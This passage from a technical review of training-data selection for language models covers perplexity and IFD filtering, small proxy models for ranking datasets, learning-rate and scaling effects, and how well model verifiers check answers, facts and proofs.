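| Perplexity, GPT-2 (124M) | 0.261 |
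| IFD, GPT-2 (124M) | 1.133 |
| IFD, GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 1.064 |
| IFD, Llama-2 7B | 1.303 |

GPT-2-XL was no better than the smallest GPT-2, but the test had only 218 instructions, so a difference of this size could be chance. Llama-2 7B's own selections did best, and still did when Li and colleagues kept 10% or 15% of the data. They attribute this to using the same model as judge and learner. GPT-2 scored the data in 8 minutes, compared with 161 for Llama-2 7B, but its selections were somewhat worse.

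GPT-2's and Llama-2 7B's perplexity scores on Alpaca agreed slightly better (0.73) than their IFD scores (0.68), yet selecting examples by perplexity gave very poor results. High agreement means that the small model can replace the large one for computing a score, but not that the score is useful for selecting data.

### Learning percentage

Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, measured difficulty by how slowly a model learns an example. They fine-tuned a small model on the whole dataset for several passes and recorded its perplexity on each example after every pass. The learning percentage for the first pass is

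$$\mathcal{LP}(1) = \frac{P_0 - P_1}{P_0 - P_n},$$

where $P_0$ is the perplexity before training, $P_1$ after one pass and $P_n$ at the end. If an example's perplexity goes from 20 to 8 to 5, the model did 80% of its learning in the first pass, so the example is easy. If it goes from 20 to 17 to 5, the figure is 20% and the example is hard. The method groups similar examples into clusters and keeps the hardest from each, so that the selection stays varied.

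A 350-million-parameter model from OPT, Meta's 2022 family of open models, selected Alpaca examples for training a 13-billion-parameter OPT model. The larger model beat one trained on the full dataset, and its average win rate was only 1.4 points lower than when it trained on its own selections. Results improved as the selecting model's size increased to 2.7 billion parameters, then levelled off at about what the 13-billion-parameter model achieved with its own selections.

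### Why a weak model can rank difficulty

GPT-2's perplexities are much higher than Llama-2 7B's on the same data, but a filter that keeps a fixed share of the data uses only their order, so the difference doesn't matter if both models rank the texts similarly. Li and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes rank texts similarly because they learn from similar text and so approximate the same statistics of language. In their comparison of what GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B selected, both models gave high scores to requests for stories and essays and low scores to requests to rewrite or edit a sentence. A model's scores can reflect that a story has more possible continuations than a corrected sentence even if the model can't write a good story.

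Small and large models may also agree more about which examples are difficult than about which are good. Kendall's tau between the learning percentages from the 350-million and 13-billion-parameter OPT models was 0.52, which means the two models put about 76% of pairs of examples in the same order. Tau was about zero between the smallest and largest Flan-T5 scorers, which judged documents through a prompt. The two comparisons used different models and data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

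A rough ranking of examples is enough for discarding a small share of the data, but not for keeping only a small share. Like Li and colleagues, Mekala and colleagues found that the selections of small and large judges overlap less as the share kept gets smaller, and they recommend a judge with at least 2.7 billion parameters for small selections.

### Tests on newer learners

GPT-2 can still pick data for models released five years after it. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, used its IFD scores to select 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4, which pairs the Alpaca instructions with answers from GPT-4. These are the learners' averages on eight benchmarks:

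| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 examples | 42.23 | 52.50 |
| Random 5% | 42.99 | 49.70 |
| 5% with the longest answers | 46.82 | 56.88 |
| 5% with the highest IFD | 46.94 | 56.81 |

IFD clearly beat random selection, but so did taking the longest answers, which requires no judge. Two methods that relied on ratings from OpenAI's models did slightly worse than both, at about 45.5 and 56.

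For Qwen, about 94% of IFD's advantage over random selection came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it scored 87% with IFD and 33% with random selection. Qwen can hardly have learned that much maths from 2,600 general examples. It seems more likely that the longer answers kept it writing out its working. Length may also explain part of the older results. The hardest 1% of Alpaca, by learning percentage, had answers about twice as long as average. Mekala and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that win rates on that test may rise with response length.

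Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did better in pairwise comparisons after training on the 10% of examples with the highest IFD than after training on all of them. Benchmark results were more mixed. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Llama's score fell from 40.9 to 35.5 with the Alpaca-GPT-4 data. Han and Huang also measured how much each example helped a model with related tasks when placed in the prompt. The highest-IFD tenth and the most helpful tenth overlapped by 10% on one dataset and 14% on the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

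The most discouraging test used much larger and more varied pools. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected 10,000 examples at a time for Llama 2 7B and averaged the results over seven tasks:

| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
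| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity to sample questions | 46.4 | 50.5 |

With the smaller pool, IFD was the best method for open-ended chat but scored only 57.9 on SQuAD, a reading test with short answers, where balanced random selection scored 80.6. This makes sense because IFD favours open-ended writing. A stronger judge might not have helped, since the perplexity scores already came from the learner's own base model.

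*D3* (2025) also found perplexity selection considerably worse than its alternatives, and IFD slightly worse than using all the data on two datasets that were already good. For code, *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) estimated how much each training sample helped with several programming tasks. Perplexity predicted this benefit poorly, and the shape of the relationship varied by task.

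### Counting tokens instead

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replaced the reference model with a table of token frequencies. Ordinary prose mixes common function words such as "the" with rarer content words in fairly steady proportions. For each document, the filter computes the mean of the tokens' log frequencies and the standard deviation of their frequencies, then discards documents far from the median on either measure. For example, a page of blank lines has an extreme mean, and a bare list of nouns has an unusual standard deviation.

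The team kept half of a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter learner on it:

| Filter | Average score | Symbolic problem solving | Filtering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 13.22 | none |
| Perplexity | 8.22 | 7.91 | 216 GPU-hours |
| Token frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 | 15 minutes |

These learners scored barely above chance on many tasks, so the exact gap may not hold at larger scales, though the frequency filter also did better with a 3-billion-parameter learner. If counting tokens works at least as well as a 137-million-parameter reference model, perplexity pruning at this scale probably mostly removes obviously malformed text.

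### What a loss score misses

**Rare but valuable text.** A model assigns high loss to kinds of text it has rarely seen, whether or not the text is good. Filtering by frequency has the same problem. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the frequency filter flagged nearly all of it as outliers. Once the Chinese text reached about 20%, the filter flagged it no more often than random selection would. They see this behavior as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from so little text. That is reasonable for a whole language, but less so for a few medical papers in a corpus of English web pages, because the model could understand those papers.

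Some examples look difficult because they are faulty. Mekala and colleagues read 250 of the hardest examples in Alpaca and found that 2.4% were faulty, including a meaningless string of numbers offered as a "feature vector" for a sentence. A human clean-up of the whole dataset had removed only 0.47%. The problem probably gets worse with stricter selection. Ten thousand examples are 5% of a pool of 200,000 but only 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million, so a method that takes the most extreme scores will collect more odd examples from the larger pool. This may be why the highest-perplexity and IFD selections got worse in the experiment by Ivison and colleagues. One remedy is to drop both extremes, and *SynthCoder* (2025) removes the 5% of code examples with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest. Whether it is better to keep hard or easy examples also depends on how many errors the data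 contain, which a later section discusses.

The scores can also change for trivial reasons. When Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean" in a request to average four numbers, the example's IFD dropped sharply.

These scores probably wouldn't detect false statements in fluent text, though none of the experiments tested this by planting some. If a well-written passage of 300 tokens has one wrong date, and the judge has learned the right one, the error might add 5 to the loss on that token. The passage's average loss would then rise by only 0.017 and its perplexity by 1.7%, much too little to move most passages into a different band. A small judge may not have learned the date, and a popular misconception may be easier to predict than the truth. IFD is little better, because a question about a date makes any date a likelier answer, including a wrong one.

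## Ranking whole datasets with small training runs

The trial trainings that Ankner and colleagues used to choose a perplexity band also work for choosing between whole datasets:

1. They train a small model, called a proxy model, on each candidate dataset.
2. They measure each proxy's loss on held-out text or its score on benchmarks.
3. They rank the datasets by those results and train the large model on the winner.

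The candidates might be rival web corpora, one corpus filtered at several thresholds, or different mixtures of web text, code and books.

A proxy model with 15 million parameters could not usefully answer a question about a document's quality, but it can still be a good judge of datasets if the ones that help it most are also the ones that help the learner most. Its capability as a judge therefore depends on how similar it is to the learner.

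### How often small runs pick the better dataset

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models: 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. The datasets included C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, along with variants that used other filters or mixtures. For every pair of datasets, the team checked whether a small proxy picked the same winner as the 1-billion-parameter models did on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The share of pairs that the proxy gets right is its decision accuracy. If $s$ is the proxy's score and $t$ is the large model's, the proxy is right about datasets $A$ and $B$ when

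$$(s_A - s_B)(t_A - t_B) > 0,$$

which means that both models score higher with the same dataset.

Proxies with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of dataset pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so the proxies ordered about 60 incorrectly. Each proxy takes only about 2% of the compute of a full-size run, so testing all 25 datasets takes a little over half the compute of one full-size run.

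Decision accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but it varied a lot between benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues could predict results on ARC Easy with 100,000 times less compute than the full-size run, but results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were nearly unpredictable at any smaller size.

How a developer scores the proxy also matters. A small model may get nearly every programming problem wrong, so its accuracy is no use for comparing datasets. But one dataset may still have raised the probability the model gives to the correct solution. When Magnusson and colleagues scored proxies by that probability, decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. On those two benchmarks, as well as MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, they could exceed 80% decision accuracy with 0.01% of the full-size model's compute, roughly what it takes to train a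 10-million-parameter proxy. Decision accuracy on two maths benchmarks stayed near chance. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny proxies tend to become inaccurate when developers optimise a mixture for maths and code together with general ability.

A proxy can also be too small. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) compared proxies to 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures of web topics. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked the mixtures much as the large models did, with a rank correlation above 0.89. The correlation was only 0.73 for 1-million-parameter proxies, which an earlier method had recommended. The team used 30-million-parameter proxies when developing Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

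### How consistently data influence models of different sizes

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how far apart in size the proxy and the learner can be. They trained models on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and web text chosen to hurt performance. They compared the proxies' losses on six test sets with those of 760-million-parameter models.

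Losses from 57-million-parameter proxies, which used 175 times less compute, generally tracked the large models' losses closely. Proxies with about 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute, still tracked them closely on four of the test sets, but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, another question-answering test. A proxy's loss could be informative even when its accuracy was no better than random guessing, which fits the results from DataDecide. But these correlations probably overstate how well proxies would do on the choices developers usually face, because Wikipedia and harmful web text are much easier to tell apart than two filtered versions of the same crawl.

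Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to pick individual training examples. They modeled the learner's loss on a target task as a sum of contributions, one from each training example. They estimated those contributions from a trained proxy and kept the examples predicted to lower the loss most. They selected data for a 760-million-parameter learner using proxies with 125, 350 and 760 million parameters.

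Every proxy's selections clearly beat random ones on both target tasks, SQuAD and LAMBADA. The benefit began to fall with the 350-million-parameter proxy, which used about 4 times less training compute than the learner. Proxies could thus use much less compute relative to the learner when comparing whole datasets than when picking examples. This is probably because a dataset's effect averages over millions of examples, so errors about single examples partly cancel. The two experiments measured different things, though, so 175 and 4 aren't directly comparable.

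Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that selecting examples with the 125-million-parameter proxy takes about six times as much compute as training the 760-million-parameter learner, because the method has to process all 80 million examples in the pool. The method would therefore make sense only for a much larger learner or for selections that developers reuse many times.

### The learning rate can reverse a ranking

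Some of the proxies' mistakes may come from how developers train them and not from their size. DataDecide used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size, but the team that trains the final model normally tunes the settings to its dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that the best dataset is therefore the one that gives the lowest loss after tuning.

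The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In one test, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 did better when trained on DCLM than on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text. A slightly higher learning rate, still within the range practitioners use, reversed the result.

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues prepared 23 datasets:

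- ten mixtures of sources from the Pile
- three established web corpora (C4, DCLM and RefinedWeb)
- six blends of web text with different shares of high-perplexity documents
- four versions of DCLM with stricter removal of repetitive text.

The proxies were Pythia-70M, GPT2-125M and OPT-125M, and the learners were GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-1B. The team tuned each learner separately for each dataset, searching over the learning rate and two other settings. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

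At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and the tuned GPT2-Large was below 0.75. At rates under 10⁻⁴, it was above 0.92 for all three proxies. Between GPT2-125M and Pythia-1B, it exceeded 0.95 when the proxy's rate was around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ instead of the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order, which is close to what DataDecide found, and 0.95 means about 90%.

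A team that trusted the top choices of a proxy trained at standard rates could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset. For comparison, the best and worst of the six web blends differed by a little over 0.2 after tuning.

**Why the order changes.** Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by looking at a single training step. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\ell$ the loss on the training data, $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on the validation text and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of gradient descent changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell$. Putting that change into a second-order Taylor expansion of the validation loss gives

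$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\underbrace{\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell}_{a} \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\underbrace{\nabla\ell^{\top}H\,\nabla\ell}_{b},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The alignment term $a$ is large when a step that helps with the training data also helps with the validation text. The curvature term $b$ measures how much the step loses by overshooting. Halving the learning rate halves the first part but quarters the second, so at a tiny rate the ranking depends almost entirely on $a$.

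Suppose dataset 1 has $a = 1$ and $b = 20$, and dataset 2 has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 10$. The change in validation loss after one step is then:

| Learning rate | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0090 | −0.0075 |
| 0.04 | −0.0240 | −0.0240 |
| 0.05 | −0.0250 | −0.0275 |

Dataset 1 is better when $\eta$ is below 0.04, and dataset 2 is better when it is above 0.04. In general, the order changes at $\eta = 2(a_1-a_2)/(b_1-b_2)$ if one dataset has both the larger $a$ and the larger $b$.

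This explains why rankings are unstable, but not why the ranking at a tiny rate should be the right one. In the example it is wrong, because when each dataset gets its own best learning rate ($a/b$, or 0.05 and 0.08), dataset 2 wins, −0.032 to −0.025. Real training takes thousands of steps, so the example doesn't refute the method, but it leaves the case for tiny rates resting mostly on the experiments. Wang and colleagues also prove that small rates preserve the order for random feature models, a simple kind of network in which only the last layer learns. The proof requires a sufficiently wide network and training data without label noise, so it is weak evidence about language models trained on web text.

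A proxy trained at a tiny learning rate hardly learns anything, so its loss mainly reflects how similar the training data are to the validation text. That text came from the Pile, as did ten of the 23 datasets. Among the six web blends, the one that performed best after tuning had the most high-perplexity text, which made up half of its total. Wang and colleagues point out that the perplexity scores measured resemblance to Wikipedia, which is only a small part of the Pile. A developer who validates on unsuitable text would presumably get a very consistent ranking that doesn't show which data best suit their purpose. Reassuringly, tiny rates also improved the rankings on nearly all of the individual Pile domains and downstream benchmarks that the team tried.

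With tiny learning rates, the rankings also varied less between random seeds, and Pythia-70M's ranking reached a correlation above 0.95 after about 27% of its training. However, all the experiments used a single pass over the data, and developers often repeat their best data.

### When good data are scarce

Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and plans to make it 10% of a 16-billion-token training run. The full run will use each of those documents 16 times, while a 1-billion-token trial with the same mixture will use each only once. Repetition becomes less useful and eventually harmful, so the trial will make a large share of excellent text look better than it will be in the full run.

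Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured this error using WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles, mixed with FineWeb. Their proxy was the same model as the learner, trained on about a sixteenth of the tokens. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the trial's estimate of the best share of FineWeb was off by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the largest possible error. Shrinking the datasets along with the run reduced the error to 0.10. In the example above, the trial would use only a sixteenth of the excellent text, so the model would again see each document 16 times.

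For the smallest model tested, with 30 million parameters, the correction raised the error from 0.25 to 0.55. Matching repetition is also not a complete fix, because models of different sizes tolerate different amounts of it. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss after seeing a Wikipedia-derived dataset 36 times than after seeing it 24 times. For an 80-million-parameter model, the loss was 0.139 lower after 24 times than after 36.

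### Crossing scaling curves

A proxy can rank the datasets correctly at its own size and still pick the wrong one for the learner. As compute grows, loss usually falls along a curve close to a power law. If it falls faster on one dataset than another, the two curves may cross.

Let $x$ be the compute used, measured in multiples of the proxy's run, and take two invented datasets:

$$L_A = 2 + x^{-0.10}, \qquad L_B = 2 + 1.1\,x^{-0.12}$$

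| Compute | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.633 |
| 10,000 | 2.398 | 2.364 |

The proxy does clearly better on A. The curves cross at $x = 1.1^{1/0.02}$, or about 117, and a learner with 10,000 times the proxy's compute does better on B.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve for each dataset to proxies of several sizes and extrapolating. None gave better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same compute. The invented example suggests that this is because small runs are noisy, and a developer would need to know the exponents very precisely to tell which side of the crossing the learner is on. If B's exponent were 0.11 instead of 0.12, the crossing would move from 117 to about 13,800.

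*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) found that the ranking of most web datasets stayed broadly the same between models with 0.13 and 1.7 billion parameters, but MixtureVitae rose from near the bottom to about the level of FineWeb-Edu. MixtureVitae contains a lot of instruction-like and reasoning material, which the smallest models may not have been able to use.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, provide the broadest evidence for crossings. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and nine by having a language model rewrite the text, then trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. For each dataset they fitted

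$$L(N,D) = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants to estimate. The data changed all five constants, and the fitted curves crossed often. Which dataset was best also depended on whether compute, model size or the supply of tokens was the limit. Ardalani and colleagues conclude that developers should test data strategies at or near the scale at which they will use them.

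These crossings may be less common than they seem. Many lie far beyond the largest models the team trained, so they depend on extrapolated curves. The team also used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for every dataset and model size, and this kind of fixed setting distorted the rankings of Wang and colleagues. DataDecide's curves appeared to cross frequently, but its 80% accuracy from a single small size implies that relatively few pairs really changed order before 1 billion parameters.

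Crossings matter most when deciding how strictly to filter. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argued that the filtering threshold should depend on the compute available for training. A later section covers evidence that unfiltered data works better when compute is high enough.

### How far the tests are from frontier training

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest runs in the experiments above were much smaller:

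| Experiment | Largest run (operations) | Llama 3.1 405B used |
|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 540,000 times more |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 320,000 times more |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 7 × 10²⁰ | 54,000 times more |
| Ardalani and colleagues | at most 3.6 × 10²¹ | at least 10,000 times more |

Even Beam's pretraining used over 4,000 times more than the largest DataDecide run.

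Developers can reduce the gap by training larger proxies, and many teams use mid-sized ones. In DataDecide, the 150-million-parameter proxies used about 44 times less compute than the models whose results they predicted. A proxy trained on 100 tokens per parameter would need about 38 billion parameters and 3.8 trillion tokens to keep that ratio for Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody knows whether proxies have to keep the ratio or only exceed some absolute size. If only absolute size matters, a much smaller proxy might work, but checking would require training several frontier-sized models that differ only in their data.

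## Checking whether an answer is correct

Small training runs can show that one collection of worked maths solutions is better than another, but they can't identify which solutions are wrong. This matters most when a model writes the training data, because many of its answers may be wrong. The usual remedy is a verifier, which judges whether each answer is correct. A model called the generator, often the learner itself, writes many answers to each question. The verifier rejects some of them, and the learner trains on the rest.

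A modest verifier may be enough if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it, so a model that doesn't know when two countries signed a treaty can't tell whether a proposed date is right. Long arguments are somewhere in between. A reader can check them step by step, but only if the author has written out the steps and the reader knows the results they rely on.

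### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a verifier helps by comparing answers before and after filtering. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$,

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f),$$

where $J(f)$ is the share of the generator's answers that are correct and $J(f_g)$ is the share after the verifier's scores have filtered or reweighted them.

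Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 32 of those 40 along with 26 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 58 accepted answers, 32 are correct, or about 55%. Filtering raises the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points, even though the verifier accepts 43% of the wrong ones.

A generator that is already right 99% of the time can't gain more than one point, however good the verifier is. The relative gap therefore divides the gain by the room for improvement:

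$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f_g) - J_x(f)}{1 - J_x(f)}\right],$$

where $J_x$ is the share correct on question $x$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions. In the example, the verifier gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. (That treats the 100 answers as answers to one question. Over a whole benchmark, the average usually differs from the overall gap divided by the overall error rate.)

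A positive gap means only that the filtered answers are more accurate. A later section covers when filtered synthetic data stop helping the learner.

### How large a model has to be to check itself

Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, write 128 answers to each question and then judge their own answers. They used base models, which have been through pretraining but not fine-tuning, and asked for verdicts in three ways:

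- The model labelled an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" was its score.
- The model wrote a short justification, then gave a score out of 10 or a yes-or-no verdict.
- The model compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

These are the results for Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K when the model wrote a justification and the filter kept answers scoring at least 8:

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
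|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 2.14 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 1.84 | 5.5 |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.69 | 8.0 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 1.84 | 8.4 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 2.47 | 15.0 |

When the models wrote out their reasoning, the relative gap rose roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, at a different rate in each model family. The absolute gap showed no clear trend and was never large here. In the fine-tuned Qwen models tested, the relationship between the relative gap and compute disappeared.

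Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves. They report that almost no method produced a positive gap for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B or Llama-2 7B. Their detailed GSM8K results clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The other two gained less than one point with written reasoning, but about 2 to 5 points with several cut-offs on the probability of "Correct". As with the document graders, a small model's probabilities seem to contain information missing from its written verdicts. Filtering by probability is risky, though, since one cut-off made Qwen-1.5 14B's answers 5.6 points less accurate. The results suggest that a verifier must be able to reason in writing before its verdicts are dependable, but they don't establish a minimum size.

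For newer models, size seems to matter less than whether the model already checks its work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something from checking their own answers, but the stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older families. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but it is plausible that a model that has already looked for mistakes while solving a problem will find few more on a second look.

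Training on self-checked answers also shrinks the gap. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 7B model also became less likely to produce even one correct answer in many attempts, apparently because it had settled on wrong answers that the verifier accepted. This decline still occurred when the 72B model was the verifier, but not when the team filtered answers by comparing them with the true ones.

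Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the generator and verifier came from different model families. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models worse at improving their own answers but better at improving answers from other model families.

### Checking facts

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than one point. The smaller Qwen-2 models did no better. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped more with maths and logic than with questions that depend on knowledge.

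However, a model can often recognise a fact it can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to recognise them.

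Larger commercial models behaved similarly with real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it filtered a set of proposed scores, half of them correct, about 87% of the scores it accepted would be correct, 37 points higher than its accuracy when asked for the scores directly.

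These results seem to contradict those of Song and colleagues, but the wrong answers came from different places. Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, so the mistakes were ones the models were already likely to produce. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves. For trivia, Song and colleagues also used only the probability of "Correct", which was their less stable method on maths. A verifier may therefore be useful for checking facts in another model's text even if it is of little use for checking its own.

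A model still has to have learned something about a fact to check it, and small models can store fewer facts. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, the smaller versions of commercial models had wider gaps between recognition and recall, but they were also worse verifiers overall. Compared with the larger versions, their ability to reject false statements dropped more than their ability to accept true ones. More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve overall checking accuracy at any size.

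Facts that change are a particular problem. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the stated position a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten. A verifier that makes this mistake would let outdated facts into the training data, even if it could state the current ones correctly.

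### Checking reasoning

Sudoku shows that an easy check can still be too hard for a small model. In the 4×4 version, every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the 72B model benefited from checking its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from 9% to 26%, while the 7B model's stayed about the same. Song and colleagues suggest that models see many examples of people checking maths during pretraining, but few of people checking Sudoku.

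A verifier can sometimes judge answers to problems it can't solve. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models almost never produced a valid open reading frame (a stretch of DNA that could encode a protein), yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. However, models that failed to solve networks of electrical resistors also made systematic errors when checking answers, which involves much the same calculation as solving the network.

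*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, using the same 15 models to generate answers and to verify them. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems when the problems were of medium difficulty, but levelled off at around 65% on hard maths problems.

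The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution. A verifier that works this way loses much of the advantage that checking has over solving.

*PRIME* (2026), a test of verifiers on maths and engineering problems, found that reasoning models are better verifiers than ordinary chat models of the same kind. Size also helped, but not much. Accuracy was 75.2% for Qwen3-4B and 81.6% for GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 30 times as many parameters.

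### Why a better learner needs a better verifier

Song and colleagues also paired generators and verifiers of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the other model held fixed, the gap was larger for more capable verifiers and smaller for more capable generators. When a small model checked a larger one, the gap wasn't always positive.

This is partly because better generators make fewer obvious mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. They used problems on which every generator had made at least one error, so the difference doesn't arise only because the stronger model's mistakes were on harder problems. The weaker generators often contradicted themselves or made other surface-level errors, while the stronger ones might miss a case early on and then reason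 consistently to a wrong answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly found that model raters had more trouble recognising wrong answers from stronger models.

Suppose two generators are each right half the time, and the same verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers from both. If it rejects 68% of the first generator's wrong answers, 74% of the answers it keeps are correct, a gain of 24 points over not filtering. If it rejects only 17% of the second generator's wrong answers, 52% of the answers it keeps are correct, a gain of 2 points.

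A moderately better verifier doesn't necessarily catch many more of a strong generator's errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank when the generator was strong, because both models missed most of the errors.

A weak judge can make the data worse. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets those 70 right and 10 more, and model B gets those 70 right and 20 more. Whenever either model is wrong, the judge is wrong too, and it gives the same answer because there are only two options. The judge therefore approves 90 of A's answers but only 80 of B's. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that such a judge always ranks the better models lower. Keeping only the answers it approves also makes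 B's data less accurate, since 70 of the 80 approved answers are correct, or 87.5%, compared with 90% before filtering. Real models' mistakes don't overlap this completely, and the problem is smaller when questions have many possible answers, because two wrong answers will often differ.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, combining its verdicts with true labels from humans can at most halve the number of labels needed to measure the model's accuracy to a given precision. This limit holds however many verdicts the judge gives.

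### Long proofs

Proofs are harder to check than final answers because one unjustified step can invalidate pages of correct work. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent when judging the same proof three times.

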